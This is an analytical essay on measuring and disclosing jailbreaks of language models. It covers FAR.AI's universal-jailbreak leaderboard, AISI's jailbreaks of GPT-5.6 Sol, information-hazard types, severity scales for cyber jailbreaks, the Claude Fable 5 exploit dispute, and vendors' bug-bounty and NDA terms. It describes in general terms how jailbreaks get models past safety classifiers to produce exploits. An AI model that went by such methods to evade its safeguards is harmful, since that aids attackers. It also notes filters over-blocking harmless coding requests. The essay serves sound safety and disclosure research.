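Suppose that testers make 1,500 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives a *p* of about 0.2%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about one in 500. A common shortcut for this bound is to divide three by the number of attempts.

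This limit applies only to attacks like those tried, chosen in the same way, and only if the trials are independent. If the 1,500 attempts are slight variations on one idea, the same defence may stop them all, and together they may provide little more evidence than one trial.

### Criticism by measurement

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is a good example of public criticism that doesn't depend on publishing a working attack. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 attacks against each model. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations of 67 building blocks, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

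Each attack was first tested on eight requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least half of these were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack had to work on at least three quarters of the full set, or 54 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
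|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The results for Grok and Gemini refute any claim that their safeguards reliably stop readily available attacks. Saying that 30% of attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks would be misleading, because that figure depends on FAR.AI's chosen mix of random attacks (6%) and expert-guided ones (77%). Many of the 448 also share building blocks, so they are not 448 separate flaws. The tests didn't assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so they don't refute a developer's claim that even a jailbroken model provides little uplift.

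The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on what is assumed about the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok at $24. A more detailed estimate by Timm and colleagues, which allows for near-duplicates and the repeated tests needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable, is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first screening. All these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking of the models stays the same under every set of assumptions that the researchers tried, so it is more trustworthy than any single price.

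For the models with no successes, $14,200 is a statistical lower limit. The researchers replaced the observed zero with three, because a search that finds three on average would still find none about 5% of the time. The 1,500-trial example uses the same reasoning, but its 0.2% limit is somewhat too low here. Only the 1,000 random attacks resemble a random sample, which raises the limit to 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 working ones in the space FAR.AI searched. An attacker searching at random might still need hundreds of tries to find one, so the zero result is still useful for estimating cost.

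The automated graders may also have missed some successes. In a check against human judgements, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses are spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. The real successes in that check all came from Gemini and an earlier Grok, so the check doesn't establish how well the graders would recognise a success on the two models that held.

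### A jailbreak in one of the models that held

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds while OpenAI fixed the problems AISI found. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse. OpenAI says this often took only hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, and some kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. AISI's public list of posts includes no separate report of these tests, so the evidence is OpenAI's own summary. The summary is fairly credible because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a finding against its own product, but it doesn't include the number of jailbreaks or the share of requests each one unlocked.

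FAR.AI and AISI tested under different conditions. FAR.AI tested the public system in the week of 13 July, after launch. It sent fixed messages through the developer's API, without adapting them to the model's responses or giving the model a long task. AISI had seen OpenAI's exact policy wording, could read the screening system's reasoning and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Its reported findings also came before the final repairs, and by launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported.

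FAR.AI's failed search is good evidence that an attacker with its toolkit and a few thousand dollars would probably not have found a universal jailbreak in that version. It is not evidence against AISI's findings. No one can tell from the two results how much of the difference came from the repairs and how much from AISI's access or persistence. To find out, someone would have to attack the released version adaptively with an ordinary account.

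The repairs don't settle the question either. OpenAI's own automated search, which used over 700,000 GPU hours, found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cyber benchmark despite the safeguards. Further work reduced the rate to 0% "for this attack", which would still be true if a variation of the attack worked. According to OpenAI, AISI expects further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it reported.

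The same contrast appeared with the previous model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and could not verify OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. A buyer who saw only the leaderboard would think better of both models than one who saw only AISI's findings. By late September AISI was publishing tests of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, and neither set of earlier results applies to that model.

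### Whether numbers without methods can be checked

Readers need a study's methods to check its numbers, but a study can publish how it measured attacks without publishing the attacks themselves. Timm and colleagues published how they built the requests, what counted as a success, how often their graders erred and how they calculated the costs. They withheld details of the successful jailbreaks that might help someone misuse a model. Readers can find most of the study's weaknesses without those details. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, readers had much less information.

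The objection is still partly right, because readers can criticise FAR.AI's design but can't confirm its counts. FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors, and it offers that version to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. It handles the access requests itself, so an unknown researcher may not get the report. Its own staff made the human judgements used to check the graders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FAR.AI tests models before release for many leading developers, which gives it working relationships in the industry it ranks. There is no sign that the counts are wrong, but the public has to take them partly on trust until an outsider repeats some of the tests.

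The objection applies to developers too. OpenAI published its "ten times" comparison without the underlying counts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks by rubrics that outsiders can't see. Critics who withhold the attack should publish their own rubric, because it is the main thing readers can still examine.

Failed searches are harder to verify than successful ones. A trusted tester can confirm one of FAR.AI's 448 jailbreaks on Grok by running it. To confirm that FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5, the tester would have to repeat the search on the same version before the developer changed the safeguards.

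## Judging how much a description would help an attacker

A critic who has found the minimum evidence needed to refute a safety claim still has to judge whether it is safe to publish. That depends on who will read it, what those readers can already do, and what stops them from doing more. A description that leaves out the prompt or contains only public information is sometimes harmless, but critics often assume that it always is.

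### Four ways a true description can be dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted these dangers into types in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. Four of his many types cover most descriptions of AI failures.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. With AI, the obvious data hazard is the exact text of a jailbreak. The model's harmful answer is another, and critics overlook it more easily. If someone posts the answer to prove that the model gave it, readers can use it without using the model. The developer can't withdraw the answer, even after blocking the jailbreak.

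An *idea hazard* is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was dangerous before anyone had designed one. A skilled reader of a report on an AI system may be able to work out the details from one sentence naming the kind of weakness.

Drawing attention to a weakness can help an attacker even when the information is already known. Bostrom calls this an *attention hazard*. He reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has a long search ahead, and defenders shorten it when they keep discussing the weaknesses that worry them most. In a 1999 memo, for example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his colleagues had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer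 he had bought in Kabul and described it in The Atlantic in 2004.

A *template hazard* comes from an example that people can copy without being told the rule behind it. Bostrom gives the example of a bad role model. A critic of an AI system can create this hazard by publishing a transcript with only the sensitive words blacked out. Readers can fill in the gaps with a different harmful request, and a fix aimed at the original wording may not stop these copies.

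"It is already public" is a decent answer to a data hazard if the same details are available in full and about as easy to find. A prompt that forty people have shared in a private chat group is much less public than one in a newspaper. The answer also works for an idea hazard if the people one is worried about already have the idea. It does not address an attention hazard, which by definition concerns information that was already available. It only partly answers a template hazard, because the elements may all be public even though nobody has yet combined them into an example that works. FAR.AI built its attacks entirely from publicly documented techniques, but still had good reason to withhold the combinations that succeeded.

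A critic should ask whether an attacker who never sees the report would soon be equally able to break the system. If so, publishing the report gives attackers little help, whatever the type of hazard.

Even a table of results with no methods can be an attention hazard. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows attackers which models are easiest to break, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* points out that when one model refuses, "an attacker can simply move to the next one". But an attacker could find the weakest models by trying each one for an afternoon, whereas a hospital or ministry choosing a supplier probably wouldn't test them. The ranking therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers.

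### Uplift depends on what else the attacker has

The uplift from a piece of information *x*, for a given attacker, is the difference between two amounts of expected harm:

uplift(*x*) = harm the attacker would do with *x* − harm the attacker would do without *x*

"Without *x*" includes everything the attacker could use instead, such as textbooks, hacking tools, a hired expert or another AI model. The same information can therefore give one attacker no uplift and another a great deal.

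A lack of information may also not be what is stopping the attacker. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker knows how to do it, can get the materials and has the skill to carry it out, and that these three conditions are independent. Suppose also that a published description raises the chance that the attacker knows how from 20% to 80%.

| | Chance of getting materials | Chance of having the skill | Success before publication | Success after |
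|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker short of materials and skill | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Attacker short only of information | 90% | 90% | 16% | 65% |

Both attackers become four times as likely to succeed, but the first gains 0.3 percentage points and the second gains 49. Somebody who says that a description "quadruples the risk" could mean either, so it helps to ask which. Even the 0.3-point gain would matter a lot if the attack could kill a million people.

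Biological weapons are the usual example of attacks limited by materials and skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, and there is no record of anyone catching the disease. Later analysis matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines. A better description of how anthrax kills people would not have given the cult a more dangerous strain.

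Hacking requires little more than a computer and an internet connection, so information is often what an attacker lacks. Working code is especially useful because an attacker can copy it freely and run it. Skill still matters, because someone has to choose a target and deal with whatever goes wrong.

A jailbreak complicates this comparison because the model may supply skill as well as facts. Unlike a leaked document, a jailbroken model can answer questions and correct its user's mistakes, and in hacking it may be able to do much of the work itself. The argument that attackers would still need an expert is therefore less reassuring for a published jailbreak than for a published paper. It is still fairly reassuring where attackers lack physical materials or hands-on laboratory practice.

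How much a published jailbreak would help an attacker depends on how much more they could do with the jailbroken model than with their other tools, and on how much easier the description makes it to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI's estimates suggest that publishing a universal jailbreak would save a competent attacker about $58 on Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 on Claude Fable 5. Everyone who reads the description would benefit from that saving, including people who have no toolkit and would never have started looking for a jailbreak.

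### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. They cover only hacking, so neither provides a score for a jailbreak that unlocks help with chemical or biological weapons.

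Anthropic's levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes, adds up the points and converts the total into a level. The Forum's reviewers give four scores, each from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware, the scores for capability gain and scope measure severity, those for ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood, and the combined total gives a rating from low to critical.

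| Axis | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0: no improvement on existing tools or models. 3: attacks about as capable as those of a model with no safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability. More points for more targets, tasks or types of attack | 0: one action or target, with no way to adapt it. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
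| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | More points when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0: a knowledgeable person has to steer it. 3: a novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Full points: public, or as good as public | 0: takes very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

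The first and third axes of Anthropic's scale are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses a professional hacker but require a language model specialist to run. If the model also produces many false leads that only an expert can sort out, the capability gain score falls because the attacker still has to supply the judgement.

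*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a standard database attack, taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

Reviewers may raise the level set by Anthropic's total but may not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness the developer can't repair soon, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another open finding. The second reason is particularly useful because the four axes don't measure how long people would remain exposed.

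A critic can use either scale to estimate what publication would add, by scoring the jailbreak as it stands and again as if it were published. A hypothetical jailbreak might score 2 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 2 for deployment and 0 for discovery on the Forum's scale, for a total of 6 out of 12. If the critic publishes the full method, anyone can look it up, so discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9. Publishing it as a finished tool that a novice can run would also raise deployment to 3, for a total of 10. Announcing only that the jailbreak exists may leave the total at 6, unless readers can guess the method from the announcement.

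For now, the framework works better as a checklist than as a calculation. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum still has to test it against a range of jailbreaks.

The discoverability axis can also weaken a vendor's incentive to repair a flaw. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores lower when a trusted reporter keeps it quiet, and a lower score makes the repair look less urgent. A vendor could then leave the flaw alone because the reporter had kept quiet, which is the situation that drove software researchers to full disclosure. A simple way to avoid this would be to base the repair deadline on the score the jailbreak would have if it became public.

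### Why zero capability gain decides the result

If a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain, Anthropic records it as CJS-0 without assigning the other three scores. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain in the Forum's framework likewise sets a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. Its example is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak scores above zero only if the model does it better.

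The rule makes sense if one thinks of risk as a product:

risk ≈ gain × breadth × ease × availability

If the gain is zero, the product is zero, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Adding points is roughly equivalent to multiplying the factors if each score is roughly the logarithm of a factor, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit". But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no finite score on the other axes can offset, so a scale that adds points needs a special rule for zero.

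The drawback is a sharp jump at the bottom of the scale. A reviewer discards the other three scores if capability gain gets zero points, but counts them all if it gets one. The rating of a broad, easy and public jailbreak therefore depends almost entirely on whether its gain is zero or merely small. That difference is hard to measure, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer zero.

The rule also works badly for flaws that several models share. Suppose that models A and B can both be jailbroken into giving some dangerous help that nothing else provides. Each jailbreak scores zero because the other model already offers the same help, and each developer can truthfully say that fixing its own model alone would change little. But if both fixed their models, the help would disappear. FAR.AI's finding that attackers can move between models is a good reason to fix all of them, but under this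 rule it becomes a reason to rate each flaw as unimportant. Reviewers could avoid this problem by excluding from the baseline any tool that has the same flaw and could also be repaired.

An uplift score of zero can also mean different things depending on why the baseline rose. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a model that finds the flaw today provides no uplift because every scanner detects it. Defenders have those scanners too, so the danger has fallen. But the baseline also rises when attackers get a better tool and defenders get nothing. A jailbreak that matched that tool would also score zero, even though the danger had grown.

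Scoring only the demonstration also puts careful critics at a disadvantage. A critic who follows the advice to collect the least evidence necessary will demonstrate a jailbreak on something harmless. Because harmless output doesn't help an attacker, the reviewer will record a zero, even if the same technique would have unlocked something much worse. The reviewer has to try the technique privately on harder tasks before deciding, and the critic should ask whether anyone did.

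Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an essay in a newsletter for security practitioners, raises a different objection, that the four axes don't measure what the model can reach. The same jailbreak matters much more on a model that can operate a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. Software security has had a similar problem with CVSS. The essay cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random, and notes that CISA has dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines. Practitioners now add other information, such as a prediction of whether attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. A comparable prediction for jailbreaks would need a record of which ones attackers use.

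A severity score helps determine how carefully the critic must handle the evidence, but it doesn't settle who was right. One jailbreak refutes a claim that nobody can break the model, even if every search engine offers the same help. A CJS-0 jailbreak may be what the critic wants, since it can refute the claim without giving attackers anything new.

### Claude Fable 5: how a disputed finding would score

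Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 might therefore have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

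Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on Friday 12 June, used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

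On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Officials published little of their reasoning for the order. Their letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Resilient Cyber interprets the concern as being that a frontier model is a national security risk if people can jailbreak it into producing offensive cyber capabilities. That was a reasonable worry on 12 June, because the model had been out for three days and a mild demonstration doesn't prove that the technique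 can't do anything worse. If officials had waited for a full comparison with other models and the technique had turned out to be serious, attackers could have used it in the meantime.

Anthropic replied that no model resists every jailbreak, and that if a narrow one justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything. It also argued that the finding gave attackers no additional capability. Its reply is a strong argument against treating every jailbreak as an emergency, but the public couldn't see the evidence needed to judge whether this one was.

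Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It says many could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried on the exploit, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed none of the capabilities specific to Mythos 5.

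It also placed the finding inside Fable 5's "safety margin". Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a harmless request that the classifiers would normally block, while a more serious one unlocks harmful behaviour. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

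**The score.** If Anthropic's comparison is right, the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

If the gain is one point instead, the other axes count. The technique worked on more than one vulnerability, so it scores above zero for breadth. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic presented the technique as very simple, which suggests a high score for ease of weaponization. The score for discoverability is unclear even in principle, because a simple technique in a confidential report fits the descriptions of both the highest and the lowest score. Anthropic gives full points to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and no points to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

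Anthropic made that question harder by summarising the technique in a sentence of its public statement to show how ordinary it was. If the uplift really was zero, the summary did no harm. But a developer that wants to play down a jailbreak is as tempted to describe the method as a critic who wants to prove one, because the method is the most persuasive evidence for both.

Anthropic reports that weaker models could reach the same results, but not how many attempts they needed, how many false findings they produced or whether the testers told them where to look. Those details matter because Anthropic rates the gain lower on its own scale when an expert has to sort good output from bad. Mitchell adds that a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack needs. If Haiku 4.5 needed fifty attempts to find what Fable 5 found in one, the gain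 from Fable 5 would be small but not zero.

Anthropic's list of prohibited and permitted uses also fits awkwardly with its account of the finding. The list puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block, and Anthropic says separately that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Yet it described the Amazon result as routine defensive work, even though the result included a demonstration exploit. Both descriptions can be defended. The safeguards let through a category of output they were meant to stop, but it gave attackers no important uplift, because defenders write such demonstrations every day and much weaker models could have written this one.

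Some evidence supports Anthropic. The government lifted the controls, but only after Anthropic had changed the safeguards, so this doesn't show that officials accepted the comparison. According to Resilient Cyber, Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, has discussed reviewing parts of the Amazon report, so at least one person outside the two companies and the government has seen some of it. On the public evidence, a capability gain at or near zero seems likely, but we would need the missing numbers to be confident that it was zero.

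Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not variations on it.

Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware says that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its post.

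Anthropic says that the filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists this among its main points. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false alarms against the filter's benefit.

The filter's benefit may be very small. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. If that comparison is right, the filter mostly moves requests from one capable model to another, while programmers put up with false alarms. The filter can keep something useful from attackers only if Fable 5 was giving them some help that Opus 4.8 does not. Anthropic might reasonably answer that it had to satisfy the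 government or wanted to guard against stronger versions of the technique, but neither would be a reason to think that the original finding was dangerous.

Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it helped design the scale and was also the company under scrutiny. It first outlined the four axes on 30 June, in the same post that defended its handling of the Amazon report, and the rule about zero gain gives its own case the lowest possible rating. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and Shevlane and Dafoe were asking in 2020, long before the Amazon report, whether attackers would have got the same knowledge anyway. Anthropic also drafted the scale with Amazon, whose researchers had reported the problem, and with Microsoft and Google, but all three develop AI models too and would benefit from a lenient scale.

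The Frontier Model Forum doesn't remove the conflict, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's, but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. A Resilient Cyber essay argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will struggle to win trust, and recommends one under a broader body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. OWASP already has a draft system for scoring AI vulnerabilities. The essay's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. The other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and people from government agencies and universities.

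Who assigns the scores matters more than who owns the scale. Anthropic has since opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, but Anthropic itself reviews the reports. In the Amazon case, an independent tester could give Fable 5 and the eight weaker models the same code and instructions, then count each model's attempts, false findings and hours taken. The tester could publish those counts without revealing the technique, and readers could use them to check whether the score of zero was right.

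## Choosing whom to tell first and how long to wait

Only the company that runs a hosted model can repair it, so a critic should normally report a jailbreak to that company first. But many developers have no channel for receiving such reports, and most of those that pay for jailbreaks require secrecy with no end date. Before sending anything, the critic should choose the recipient and the waiting period together, because the terms attached to the first report may limit what the critic can say later.

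### Five possible recipients

- The developer can fix the flaw and has logs that may show whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Its weakness as a recipient is that it has a commercial reason to play the finding down.
- Other developers may have the same flaw in their own models. If the critic tells only one company, the others' models stay open to attack, although each extra recipient is another possible source of a leak.
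- A coordinator such as CERT/CC can find out which companies are affected and hold them all to one embargo, the agreed period in which a reported flaw stays private. It can also press a company that ignores unknown researchers.
- A government institute, such as AISI in Britain or CAISI in the United States, can reproduce a dangerous result and doesn't compete with the developer. But a government may act before anyone has checked the finding properly. US officials restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, on evidence that the public has never seen.
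- The public can stop relying on the system. Going public first makes sense when the evidence contains nothing an attacker can use, such as a comparison drawn from the developer's own tables.

If the evidence is dangerous, critics usually tell the developer first, along with any other developer whose model has the same flaw. They involve a coordinator when several companies are affected or when the developer doesn't answer. A government institute is a good early choice when the jailbreak produces something the critic isn't competent to assess, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

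### What the developers' channels accept

OpenAI handles jailbreaks separately from most other safety problems. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as text from an outsider hijacking a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, separate fix. It runs private programmes for some kinds of harm, and in July OpenAI (2026) made the one for biology permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the previous round, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In November OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws,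 according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, so lack of money doesn't explain the public programme's narrow scope.

Anthropic has three reporting channels with very different terms. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

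Anthropic's general bug bounty covers its software and infrastructure. The May 2026 version of the policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. For flaws within its scope, the policy offers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The policy also leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies. It's unclear whether either promise covers someone who emails a jailbreak.

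Anthropic's newest channel accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as much more open than usual. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. They think Anthropic opened the channel because of pressure after the US government's order, rather than because hacking is a more serious risk than biology.

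The timing supports them, but there is also a decent safety reason for stricter terms in biology. Companies can patch the software that a hacking jailbreak helps to attack, whereas nobody can quickly protect people against a new pathogen. This supports keeping prompts and answers secret permanently, but it doesn't explain why a researcher isn't allowed to say that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

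Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google instead directs people to reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a "thumbs-down" button, with no acknowledgement, and a form for unlawful content, with no promise of action. Neither has a place to describe the jailbreak method.

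| Channel | Are jailbreaks accepted? | Reward | Terms of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology programme | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| OpenAI, public safety programme | No, with case-by-case exceptions | Varies | Not specific to jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, biology programme | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA that still applies after a fix |
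| Anthropic, cyber programme | Those that work on Fable 5, from anyone | None | Coordinated timing, no NDA |
| Anthropic, general programme | No, but there is an email address | None offered for jailbreaks | Unclear for jailbreaks |
| Google DeepMind | No, only feedback tools in the product | None | None |
| SpaceXAI | No, but there is an email address | None | None |
| Meta | No | None | None |

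Developers change these terms often, so a critic should read the current page on the day of reporting and save a copy.

### Why so many vendors exclude jailbreaks

The exclusions are common outside the largest companies too. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% paid for reports of flaws. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

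Three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, while all of the policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest.

The study ends in August 2025, so it misses the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic opened in 2026. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the terms of private bounties, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix a reported flaw, as the coding company Cursor has done. The 36% therefore fairly measures how often a stranger would find no way to report a flaw, but not how often vendors would ignore a report.

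Google told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. It also thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for a problem that takes so long to fix. The point about sessions makes sense in software security, where a serious flaw usually lets an attacker harm other customers. But a customer who uses a jailbreak may harm someone who has never used the product. Google's reasoning explains why its software security team doesn't want these reports, but not why nobody else at Google should receive them.

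The argument about feasibility is weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of universal jailbreaks and presumably find the reports useful. OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour are a poor fit for bug bounties because it can't fix them directly. But even if no developer can eliminate all jailbreaks, a developer may be able to block the reported one and others close to it.

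### The case for and against non-disclosure agreements

An NDA protects people while the developer works on a fix, because it bars participants from posting the jailbreak. It also gives the developer more assurance than a stranger's promise, which may make the developer more willing to let outsiders test its safeguards closely. Anthropic gives participants free access to a test version of its model and shares its set of harmful questions with them. It has good reason to keep those questions private forever, since they show which biological information it considers dangerous.

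Paid programmes may also keep jailbreaks off the black market. Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. A critic of NDAs therefore has to consider what would happen if developers dropped the programmes along with the NDAs.

The main objection is that the current agreements last longer and cover more than this protection requires. A developer can fix a flaw in a week and still forbid the person who found it from ever mentioning it. The agreements also don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements keep governments from learning of the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some capable people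 apparently refuse to sign. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that a participant whose submission was rejected would still have to stay silent. A few forum comments don't show how many researchers stay away, but the commenters identified a real defect in the terms.

Anthropic treats flaws that it finds in other people's software differently. Under its coordinated disclosure policy, it aims to share the details with defenders after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, unless there is a compelling security reason not to. One could defend the difference on the grounds that a blocked jailbreak, unlike most patched flaws, may work again after small changes. That is a good reason to keep the method secret for longer, but not to hide how severe the jailbreak was or how long the repair took.

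Barton-Cooper and Gleave sensibly propose that the NDA cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.

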